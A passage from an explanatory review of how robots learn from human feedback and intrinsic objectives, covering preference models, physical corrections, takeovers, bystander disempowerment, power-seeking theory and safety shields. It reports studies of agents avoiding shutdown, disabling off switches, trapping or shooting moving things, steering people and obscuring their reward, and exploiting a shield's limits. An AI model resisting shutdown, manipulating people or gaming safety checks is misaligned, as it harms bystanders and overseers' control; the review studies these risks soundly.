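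Informed consent also changes the data. Cui and colleagues obtained participants' consent but did not tell them what the recordings were for until the end. This was reasonable in a short experiment, but the purpose can't stay secret when a robot works in someone's home every day. Once people know that it learns from their faces, some will frown at it on purpose, and the feedback is no longer implicit. Deliberate feedback may be harmless, or even helpful, if the person is the robot's only user. Cui and colleagues point out that it could harm others, for example if somebody manipulated a hospital robot that was learning to move through busy walkways without causing disruption.

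They also warn that a decoder may work badly for groups who are rare in its training data. Training it on the individual user would help, but the robot would have to collect more recordings of that person. It can't do that for bystanders, whom it may see only once, so their reactions are the ones it is most likely to misread.

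## What do people still have to teach deliberately?

A robot that clears a table can put the cups in the sink or in the dishwasher. Both choices are predictable, keep the robot out of people's way and leave people with about the same options afterwards, so intrinsic objectives give the robot no reason to prefer one. The person who lives there probably does prefer one. A frown might show the robot that it chose wrongly, but somebody still has to teach it where the cups go.

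People can deliberately teach a robot by picking the better of two attempts, by pushing its arm onto a better path, or by taking over the controls when it makes a mistake. All of these methods take a person's time, so it matters how much the robot learns from each one.

### Choosing the better of two clips

Most people would struggle to rate a hundred robot movements consistently on a scale, but they can usually watch two short clips and say which is better. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, turn such choices into a reward function with the Bradley-Terry model:

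$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B, and $R(A)$ is the total reward over the steps in clip A. The probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either clip. If they differ by 1, the person has a 73% chance of picking the clip with the higher total, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%.

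The reward function is a neural network that starts with arbitrary outputs. Training adjusts it to make the person's choices more probable, and the error for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. Suppose the network gives clip A a total reward one point higher than clip B's. If the person picks A, the error is 0.31, and training moves the totals slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the error is 1.31, and training pushes them the other way nearly three times as strongly. The robot then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a policy for this reward.

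A single choice can be very informative when the reward has only one unknown weight. In the corridor example, if a person prefers the robot to wait rather than squeeze past, the weight $w$ on closeness must be above 10. If the same person prefers it to squeeze past rather than wait so long that it arrives after 20 seconds, $w$ must be below 16.7. These two answers narrow the weight to a fairly small range, if the person answered carefully and cared only about time and closeness.

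In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of feedback narrow the possible reward weights in a small simulated environment. They used five queries of each kind and repeated the test with many random sets of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest range of weights and emergency stops the largest. A demonstration rules out all weights under which some other action along the way would have been better, while a comparison rules out only those that would reverse one choice. With unlimited feedback, however, comparisons narrowed the weights most, because people can compare any two paths, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate.

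This analysis counts queries rather than the time they take. Guiding a robot arm through a whole task takes much longer than choosing between two clips, so five demonstrations may well take a person longer than fifty comparisons. The analysis also treats each answer as a certain fact about the reward, although people can answer wrongly.

### Pushing the robot onto a better path

A person standing next to a robot arm can correct it immediately by pushing it. Many robots yield to a push and then carry on as before. To learn from the push, a robot has to infer why the person preferred the new path.

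*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way a robot learns from a person's pushes. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the path's length and its distance from obstacles. When a person pushes the robot, a program bends the planned path in the direction of the push, then raises the probability of weights that would make the bent path worth the effort of pushing.

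A simplified example ignores the effort and uses the Bradley-Terry model to compare the new path with the old one. Suppose an arm scores its paths like the robot in the corridor, and it is unsure whether a woman's weight on closeness is 2 or 10, with a probability of 0.5 for each. She pushes it onto a path that takes 2 seconds longer but intrudes 0.4 m less. This changes the reward by $0.4w - 2$:

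| Possible weight | Change in reward | Probability that she prefers the new path | Probability of this weight after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The last column is each probability of the push divided by the sum of the two. The average weight rises from 6 to 8.3. The robot plans the rest of its movement with this new average, so it will keep further away from her without another push.

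This works less well when one push makes sense only together with the next. Li and colleagues give the example of two arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. A person can push only one arm at a time, and the first push squeezes the bag. A robot that interprets each push separately learns that the person doesn't mind squashed groceries. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of $K$ pushes:

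$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha^{K-i} R(\xi_i; \theta) - c \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_i \rVert^2$$

$\xi_i$ is the path after push $i$, $a_i$ is the force of the push, and $\theta$ is a possible set of weights. The constant $\alpha$ makes earlier paths count for less, and $c$ is the penalty for effort. For each set of weights, the program compares $D$ with the highest score any sequence of $K$ pushes could have achieved. If the person's pushes score close to that maximum, the weights are probably right. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the program does it before the person arrives.

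Nine people tested this with two real arms and a grocery bag, in five episodes each. The arms started towards the wrong container and took no account of how full the bag was. The robot had to identify the right reward out of three candidates:

| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Correct reward identified |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| From the final path only | 53% |
| Separately | 31% |

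With three candidates, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the robot learned nothing useful by interpreting the pushes separately. Interpreting them as a sequence clearly worked better here, although the task seems designed to show the problem. In a simpler online test with a single robot, looking only at the final path worked about as well as interpreting the sequence.

Li and colleagues also told participants which preference to teach and showed them an ideal path. Everyone in the grocery test apparently taught the same preference, so any method biased towards that preference would have scored well. Teaching took little effort, at five episodes per person, but the robot had only three possibilities to consider and would have far more in a real kitchen.

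### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a well-interpreted push can have several explanations. If a man drags a robot's arm away from his laptop, he also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that he move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual scene while he moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Only the objects have changed, so they must explain the difference. He can also replace an empty cup with a full one to show that he is worried about spills.

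Each edit produces a series of scenes that runs from bad to acceptable. A network uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to learn a cost that falls along the series. Ngui and colleagues compared three networks of their own with an earlier method that has much less information about the objects.

In one test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. When the training examples showed the arm moving away, all of the networks penalized the area around both objects instead of just the laptop. When the examples showed the laptop moving away, one of the new networks learned a penalty close to the correct one. This network uses hand-designed measurements of how the gripper relates to each object. The other two learn these relations themselves, and they penalized too large an area.

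Those two did better in another test, where the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. So no network did best in every test, and the advantage of moving objects depends partly on how the robot represents them.

The researchers made all the training examples themselves, so the effort required of users is unknown. They plan to study how people choose whether to correct the robot or change the scene. Some people may find it easier to move the real laptop and leave it in its new place.

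### Treating a takeover as a penalty

People who supervise a robot often take over when it is about to make a mistake. In interactive imitation learning, the robot then copies what the person did. This helps the robot recover from situations that never came up in the original demonstrations, but it also copies the person's limitations. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car should learn to avoid getting into that position, rather than to brake hard at the last moment.

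Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) trains the robot with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action five steps before the penalized step has a discounted return of −0.59 if it leads inevitably to the takeover, so the robot also learns to avoid the earlier action. The person can steer for a few steps and then return control. The robot keeps those steps as training data, but it doesn't assume that the person steered well.

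The person still has to choose the right moments to take over. Luo and colleagues modelled this with simulated experts who took over with high probability, such as 0.95, when they judged the robot's action to be worse than their own by more than a set margin. The model separates the ability to judge an action from the ability to perform it, since people can often recognise a bad parking attempt without being able to park any better.

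On simulated tasks such as walking and handling a pen, RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger, a standard family of interactive imitation methods. The advantage was larger with worse experts, as we would expect if RLIF depends less on copying them. The researchers also used RLIF to train a real robot arm while a person watched and intervened with a 3D mouse.

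Unlike simulated experts, human supervisors get tired and distracted. They have to watch the robot continuously, even if they rarely touch the controls, and this is probably the method's main demand on people. If the supervisor looks away, the robot gets the same zero for a mistake as for good behaviour, much as it does when a decoder detects no error signal in someone's brain. A robot can also avoid the penalty forever by standing still, unless the supervisor treats unnecessary waiting as a mistake and takes over.

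### Exploring before asking for help

An untrained robot moves more or less at random, so there is little point in asking someone which of two movements is better. In PEBBLE, the robot therefore explores before it asks any questions. Its intrinsic reward at this stage is an estimate of entropy over its whole state. Mehta and colleagues' robot arm used the same estimate for the positions of objects.

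The robot then shows people pairs of clips. It can choose them at random or pick those for which the current reward network's prediction of the answer is least certain. Each time the network changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all the robot's past experience. Without this step, the robot would learn from a mixture of current rewards and old ones that people's later answers had contradicted.

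Lee and colleagues report that exploring first substantially increases how much the robot learns from each question, and that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. An earlier method by Christiano and colleagues already needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, but it couldn't reuse old experience as PEBBLE does. The intrinsic objective only gives people better clips to compare, and their answers determine what the robot learns to do.

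Thomaz and Breazeal's *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* describes a robot called Leonardo that learned to operate a toy box with buttons, switches and a lid. Leonardo had two internal drives. The novelty drive rose after an unfamiliar event, and the robot then tried to learn how to make the event happen again. The mastery drive measured how often the robot's known tasks succeeded, and the robot practised them when success was low. A person could suggest an action, point out an interesting result or move the box. Suggestions made an action more likely, but the robot could still practise something else.

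Thomaz and Breazeal compared one session in which Leonardo learned alone with one in which it had a human partner. Five of the six tasks it learned with the partner came from actions the partner suggested. The partner also moved the box around, which helped Leonardo learn that some tasks don't depend on the box's position.

In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak report a larger experiment in which nine people with no special training taught Leonardo. The researchers asked each person to help it learn to turn a light blue, open the lid and play a song.

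| Average | Alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before first reaching one of the goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks learned | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Starting states, out of five, from which it could later open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |

The teachers got the robot to their goals sooner and made it better at opening the lid, but it learned fewer tasks overall. Teaching saved the robot about eight actions, though the teacher had to sit through the session. The teachers concentrated on the two easier goals, and none focused on the song. Measuring how much teaching the robot's own exploration saved would have required a third group that taught a robot with no drives of its own.

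Their experiment with a smaller robot, Junior, shows why learning alone and learning from people can complement each other. Junior learned what happened when it poked or grasped five objects, either by systematically trying 756 combinations or by acting on objects that 14 people placed in front of it. One box opened only in a particular orientation and at certain distances. People noticed this and gave many examples close to the point where it stopped opening, so Junior predicted the rare openings better from their examples than from its own. But 29% of the people never noticed that poking could tip some objects over, and gave no examples of it.

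In *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013) applied the idea to more complicated movements. Their simulated arm had to learn to place a fishing float anywhere it could reach on the water, using movements with 25 adjustable numbers each. The robot divided the water into regions and chose most of its own targets in regions where its accuracy was changing fastest. After every 30 movements, it received a demonstration, imitated it with small variations for a while, then went back to choosing its own targets.

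After 5,000 movements, the robot that combined exploration with imitation had half the average error of a robot that moved at random. Robots that only explored or only imitated did about equally well, with errors between those two. The imitation-only robot received the same number of demonstrations, about 166, so the combination got better results from the same amount of teaching. The experiment doesn't show how few demonstrations would have been enough.

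One of the researchers gave the human demonstrations. These helped the combined method slightly more than carefully chosen demonstrations from another robot, even though the arm couldn't reproduce the human movements exactly. The human demonstrations all had a similar shape, which probably helped the robot generalise from them.

In later systems, the robot often asks for input instead of receiving it on a fixed schedule. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In one, by Hou and colleagues, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot started learning took longer, reported a higher mental workload and gave more redundant examples than those whose robot asked for examples as it learned. In another, by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot that asked comparison questions after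 demonstrations did better than one that used demonstrations alone. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of human input matters more than the amount. The evidence comes from a few very different studies, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind PEBBLE.

### Inconsistent teachers

The Bradley-Terry model allows for people choosing the worse clip now and then. Larian and colleagues also multiply the rewards by $\beta$, the same measure of a person's reliability as in goal inference. The person's choices then depend only on $\beta$ times the difference in reward between the two clips. Someone who picks the safer clip 73% of the time might be a careful person who slightly prefers it ($\beta = 1$ and a difference of 1) or a distracted one who strongly prefers it ($\beta = 0.1$ and a difference of 10). The robot can't tell which from these answers, but it would need to know in order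 to weigh safety against a separate reward for speed.

Takeovers have a similar problem. If a supervisor takes over at random, every action has the same expected penalty, so the robot can't learn which ones were mistakes. If one of two supervisors is much more nervous than the other, the robot may learn to behave differently depending on who is on duty, or average their standards if it can't tell them apart.

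People also change how they teach according to what they think the robot has learned. They can't see its weights, so they judge from its behaviour. Dallas and colleagues describe studies in which scripted movements or shifts of gaze made a robot look responsive, although it wasn't learning. Teachers exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to suit the robot, but this didn't change its later behaviour.

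The opposite mismatch could mislead a robot that does learn. Suppose the robot updates its plan only at the end of the day, so the woman who pushed the arm sees no change and pushes it again in the same way. If the robot treats the second push as new evidence, it raises the probability that her weight is 10 from 0.79 to 0.94, although she was only repeating herself.

Leonardo partly addressed this by looking surprised when it started learning a new task and nodding when somebody named one, so a teacher could follow what was happening. Such signals help only if they match what the robot is learning. The review mistakenly lists RLIF among the systems that don't learn from the interaction, even though RLIF retrains the robot's policy after every trial.

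### Features the robot does not represent

A robot that learns feature weights can adjust only the weights of features it already represents. Suppose an arm represents path length and distance from people, and a man pushes it down because the cup it is carrying drips when lifted too high. The robot has no weight for dripping, so it will probably infer that he wants a different distance or a different path, and every further push will make it more confident in the wrong explanation.

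Ngui and colleagues describe two earlier responses to this problem by Bobu and colleagues. In one, the robot estimates how well its known features explain a correction, so it can learn less from pushes they explain poorly. In the other, it asks the person to teach the missing feature by moving the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. The man could start with the cup held high and then lower it.

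What people can teach a robot depends on what it can observe. In Ngui and colleagues' system, designers specify by hand each object's type and whether it is open, fragile or hot. A person can teach the robot to keep hot cups away from a laptop, but can't teach it about sticky ones unless somebody adds stickiness to those properties.

A neural network that learns its reward from clips doesn't need a list of features, but people may still see more in a clip than the network receives. If the network receives only joint angles while the person watches a video that shows the cup dripping, the network can get identical data for two clips that look very different to the person. Even a careful person's choices will then seem inconsistent.

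### One person's preferences applied to everyone

Suppose a hospital collects comparisons from many people, and 70% of the answers favour a robot that squeezes past quickly over one that waits. The Bradley-Terry model treats the other 30% as noise in a single shared preference, and the split corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ in favour of squeezing past. A robot that maximises the learned reward will then squeeze past every time, even when it meets someone who would rather it waited.

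Pooled choices also don't show how much each person minds. A choice that saves the majority a few seconds might make the patient with the walking frame afraid of falling. The porter who passes the robot forty times a day will also have many more chances to correct it than the patient, so the robot could learn mostly the porter's preferences even if nobody intended this.

If a robot can recognise its regular users, it could keep separate weights for each of them, so that the porter's impatience doesn't affect how it behaves around the patient. But a visitor who walks down the corridor once has never compared two clips or pushed the robot's arm, so the robot has to rely on what other people taught it. Asking every visitor to teach it first would usually bother them much more than the behaviour they might want to correct.

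## What harm can an intrinsic objective do to people in the shared space?

A visitor who walks down a hospital corridor once has no chance to teach the robot there, but still has to get past it. If the robot's objective is to increase a nurse's empowerment, it might move a laundry trolley out of her way and leave it in front of the door the visitor was about to use. The robot's score goes up, and blocking the visitor's route doesn't lower it.

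Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. A robot that isn't helping anyone can also do harm, because it may score higher by keeping its own options open at people's expense or by changing how people behave.

### Measuring what the bystander loses

Yang and colleagues add up effective empowerment over time for the bystander $B$, with later steps counting for less:

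$$J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_B(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, and $\mathcal{E}_B(s_t)$ is the mutual information between the bystander's next few actions and the state that follows them. Bystander disempowerment is the drop in this total compared with a reference assistant:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero.

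Suppose a box blocks one of the user's two routes, and the only other place to put it would block one of the bystander's two routes. When both routes are open, each person takes each one half the time. Moving the box gives the user 1 bit and takes 1 bit from the bystander. If the reference assistant would have left the box alone, $D_B$ for moving it is 1 bit. If the reference assistant would have moved the box half the time, $D_B$ is only 0.5 bits, although the bystander is left with one route in both cases.

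Yang and colleagues also state a theorem about assistants that keep making such trades. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. The quantity $\eta$ measures how much more often the trained assistant chooses these actions than the reference assistant would. The most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does is $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$. Then

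$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; D_B > 0$$

For example, if ten extra trade-offs each take at least 0.2 bits from the bystander, the total loss is at least 2 bits, which outweighs gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere.

The theorem amounts to little more than the claim that the bystander ends up worse off if the losses exceed the gains. The proof also seems to count some losses more than once, because $\delta_B$ already includes effects on the future. Suppose the assistant needs three pushes to get the box into the bystander's route, any other action would jam the box for good, and the bystander loses 1 bit in total from the finished move. A reference assistant that acts at random would rarely manage all three pushes, so each push counts as a loss of nearly 1 bit, and the theorem adds them up to nearly 3. If the assistant had given the bystander 2 bits earlier, the theorem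 would wrongly predict a net loss. Small trade-offs can still add up, but the theorem doesn't help a designer predict when a robot will make them.

### Giving the bystander a weight

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$J_U + \lambda J_B$$

Moving the box now changes the score by $1 - \lambda$, so the robot moves it if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and leaves it if $\lambda$ is 2. If $\lambda$ is 1, the two choices score the same. If the box would block two bystanders who each lose 1 bit, the change is $1 - 2\lambda$, and the robot leaves it if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, like the weight $w$ in the corridor, and it sets how much of a visitor's freedom is worth one bit of a nurse's.

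The weight needed also depends on the bystander's habits, because effective empowerment counts only the choices that people make:

| How often the bystander takes the route that the box would block | Loss if the robot moves the box | Weight above which the box stays |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.47 bits | 2.1 |
| Always | 0 bits | No weight is enough |

The last row is worrying because a cleaner who always uses the same door has no effective empowerment there to lose. The robot can therefore block the door without lowering its score, however much weight the designer gives her, even though she would presumably mind more than anybody else.

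### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to find out how often disempowerment happens. It is a set of simulated 5 × 5 grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people plan the shortest path to a goal and get a new goal when they arrive. Their behavior is fixed, so they never learn to avoid the assistant or complain about it.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The reference assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander:

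| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference in the first two rows but a large one in the last two. The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant estimated empowerment by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

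Greater ability sometimes reduced the harm. Among assistants that maximised empowerment, the rate fell significantly, from 56% to 31%, when they could move boxes from anywhere. The researchers think such an assistant has more ways to help the user and is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

The paper describes disempowerment as a general phenomenon, but if it counted every decrease, however small, as its definition implies, an assistant whose effects on the bystander were pure chance would score about 50%. Five of the eight rates are near that level, between 43% and 61%. At 27%, the bystander had at least as much control as with a random assistant in nearly three-quarters of the layouts. The 96% for the freezing assistant is far too high to be chance. The program that generated the layouts also starts the user in a spot where boxes can hem them in, so these figures can't be used to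 estimate how often the problem would occur in a real building.

The measurements don't quite match the definition either. The program estimates empowerment as if everybody, including the assistant, moved at random for three steps. This estimate would count the cleaner's blocked door as a loss, which seems an improvement, but it measures what people could do rather than the influence they actually use. Under the strict definition, simulated people who follow a planned path to a known goal would have very little empowerment.

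The recorded behaviour is perhaps more informative than the rates. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them shoved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant narrowed an open area to a single gap and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This third case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, it would presumably not count as harm.

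Yang and colleagues also tried weighting the two people equally in 110 more layouts. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Counting both people increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. The researchers note that there is no ground truth for how much each person should count, and that a robot would have to know what actions every bystander can take.

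A robot that has its own errand and nobody in particular to help can avoid favouring one person over others. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this approach by using the empowerment of the people around a navigating robot as the robot's intrinsic reward. It calculates empowerment from a map of the free and occupied space around each person.

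### Robots that keep their own options open

Some intrinsic objectives reward a robot for its own empowerment. Such an objective can put the robot in direct competition with people for space. For example, a robot standing in the only doorway between two rooms can go either way, but it blocks the people behind it.

A robot may also benefit from options when its objective never mentions them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

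$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest return the agent can get from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average covers many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

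Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a ward with three rooms and stay in whichever it chooses. Each of these four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 once it is off and 3/4 in the ward, since the best of three random numbers averages 3/4. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 orders. In 18 of them, the best outcome is one of the rooms, and in those cases a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward should not switch off.

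Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. When one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers and more besides, most reward functions favour the larger set of options. Their results have important conditions:

- **The policy is optimal.** Real robots learn imperfect policies. The researchers expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they do not prove it.
- **The world is finite and the robot sees all of it.** A robot in a corridor doesn't know what is behind the doors.
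- **Every arrangement of rewards counts equally.** Engineers do not assign rewards by shuffling them, and a robot that gets its highest reward for returning to its dock will return to its dock.

They also do not show that people lose out when a robot gains power. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why this disempowers other agents. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the same line of theory to argue for robots that give people more choice, so the mathematics alone doesn't imply an advantage for the robot over the person.

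Philosophers disagree about how far to take such results. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats self-preservation as a form of power-seeking, because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, because they may refuse to sacrifice their other goals for power. This objection addresses arguments that AI will disempower humanity as a whole, which would require agents to accept that outcome for the sake of power.

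This is less reassuring about a blocked doorway, because a robot whose score includes nothing about other people's routes has no competing goal to sacrifice when it blocks one. But the theorems describe most reward functions, so they are a poor guide to any single intrinsic objective. SACSoN's counterfactual penalty is lowest when the robot stops, and the heavily penalised Pepper mostly waited, so neither robot was seeking more options. The details of an objective also matter, and they affected whether Krakovna and colleagues' agents disabled their off switch.

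### Making people easier to predict

A robot with a predictability objective can improve its predictions by learning more about people or by limiting what they do. Suppose a woman divides her day equally between four rooms. The entropy of her position is 2 bits. If a robot shuts her in one room, the entropy falls to zero.

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents on an objective much like this. The agent sees only part of its surroundings and keeps beliefs about the rest. It is rewarded, approximately, for keeping the entropy of these beliefs low over the whole episode, so it has to find out where things are and then keep them there. The paper illustrates this with an agent that finds a wandering goat and builds a fence around it.

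They tested the method in three simulated settings without any task reward: two rooms with moving particles that the agent could stop, an arena of approaching monsters that it could shoot, and a large room with a bouncing box. For comparison, they trained agents on other objectives:

| What the objective rewarded | What the agent tended to do |
|---|---|
| Few surprises in what it sees | Hid from the moving things |
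| Gaining information about its surroundings | Found them and watched |
| Low entropy over time, including things out of sight | Found them and stopped, trapped or shot them |

The agent rewarded for low entropy over time did not leave the moving things alone, though all three approaches sound like sensible ways for a robot to deal with uncertainty. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, such an agent might learn to "trap or destroy" living things unless cooperating with them seemed a better way to avoid uncertainty. They tested it only on simulated objects. Even without a gun, a real robot near people could close a door or stand in front of one. The greeting Pepper could do neither, so its polite behavior is weak evidence that a more mobile robot with the same kind of reward would leave people free to move.

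Influence can also be gentler. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, rewarded a robot for keeping its partner's strategy the same from one encounter to the next:

$$R = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z^j, z^{j-1})$$

Here $z^j$ is the robot's estimate of the partner's strategy in encounter $j$, and $d$ measures how much that estimate has changed. In most of the tests, $d$ is 1 for any change and 0 for none. With $\beta = 0.2$, a change of strategy therefore counts the same as losing 0.25 of task reward. The robot accepts that penalty when it must, but otherwise it looks for behaviour that leads its partner to settle on one strategy.

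A stability reward can benefit both sides. In a simulated driving task, the other car kept to a convention if the robot car changed lanes early enough, and only the robot with the stability reward learned to avoid all collisions. In another task, a robot arm had to end each encounter raised above the table. The researchers compare this to a robot waiter moving its arm away so as not to intimidate the person taking the food.

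But the formula rewards any stable strategy, including one that the partner dislikes. If someone stops using the kitchen because the robot is always there, their strategy is perfectly stable. Only the task reward could penalise this, and it may not account for the person's need to use the kitchen. Wang and colleagues used simulated partners and leave open how a robot should stabilise a human's behaviour.

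A robot can learn to steer people without being rewarded for steering them. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), the researchers trained a robot to maximise its own reward over repeated encounters with a partner who adapted to it. In their running example, a person picks up whichever block the robot reached for last time. The robot does best when both reach for the block closest to the robot, so it learns to guide the person to that block. To learn this, it needs only a model of how people respond and an objective that includes reward from later encounters.

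A robot's influence on people can fade over time. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), people drove repeatedly alongside an autonomous car, online and in person. As they adapted to the car, a common method of influencing them stopped working. The researchers then made the robot's behaviour less predictable and deliberately obscured its reward function. That may be useful in traffic if it stops drivers from exploiting a cautious car. In a shared kitchen, it would make it harder for people to notice the robot's influence and object to it.

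### Speed, force and distance limits

None of these objectives reliably prevents physical injury. Someone with a broken leg moves around less and is easier to predict. Adding a penalty for collisions helps, but a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, as it did in several of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. Engineers therefore usually impose physical safety as a constraint that the robot can't trade against its score:

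$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to the robot stopping before any contact}$$

where $G$ is the discounted return. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, enforce this with a shield, a separate program that checks a learning robot arm's movements before the arm carries them out. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and later work use the same basic procedure:

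1. The learned policy proposes a movement. The shield plans a short piece of it, followed by a failsafe movement that brings the arm to a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy until the arm has stopped. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) gives 1.6 m/s as an example of the maximum speed for a body part.
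3. If these spaces don't overlap, the arm carries out the short piece, and the shield checks again.
4. If they do overlap, the arm follows the last failsafe movement that passed the check.

The arm starts from a stop and always has a verified way to stop again, so the guarantee carries over from each step to the next. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, so it also holds early in training, when the arm moves almost at random. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that frequent checks make the shield less restrictive. The policy chooses an action only every few steps, but the shield checks at every step, so it can wait longer before intervening.

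Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person and needs half a second to stop. It travels 0.25 m while braking, and if the person's hand is moving towards it at 1.6 m/s, the hand covers 0.8 m in that time. The arm therefore has to start braking when the gap is 1.05 m. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it stops in a quarter of a second and needs a gap of only 0.46 m, so it can work much closer to people.

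A robot that has to hand somebody a cup can't keep away from them. For such tasks, *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for robots that work with people, includes a second mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact, which should make the contact painless.

These guarantees still depend on human choices. Someone who lunges faster than the assumed maximum speed could reach the arm before it stops, and raising that maximum would make the arm brake earlier for everyone. But the designer can debate the number separately from the task, and the task reward will not change it.

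### What the standard covers

The relevant standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. The preview of the current Part 1, published in February 2025, lists requirements for monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, keeping robots and people apart, and limiting power and force (ISO, 2025). The new edition replaces the 2011 edition and includes material from a separate specification for collaborative robots. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe with an empty gripper may be unsafe when it holds a knife.

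The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. Part 2, on complete robot applications, also excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, household products, service robots that the public can reach, and the hazards of arms moving around on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). It therefore doesn't cover a Pepper robot in a cafeteria, an arm that feeds a patient or a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. Engineers can borrow its methods for these robots, but a limit meant for trained adults may not suit a child or a patient with a walking frame.

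Even where the limits apply, they cover only physical contact. The shield treats a stopped robot as safe wherever it stops, including in a doorway. The limits would allow the assistant that stood on the bystander's goal, and a robot that herded people around a building from a metre away. SACSoN's personal-space term has the same gap because it measures only how close the robot comes.

A shield can even give a robot a reason to influence people. It slows the robot only when somebody is near, so a robot rewarded for finishing quickly gets more reward when people keep away. If the robot found that sudden movements at a permitted distance made people step back, it could learn to startle them without breaking a safety limit.

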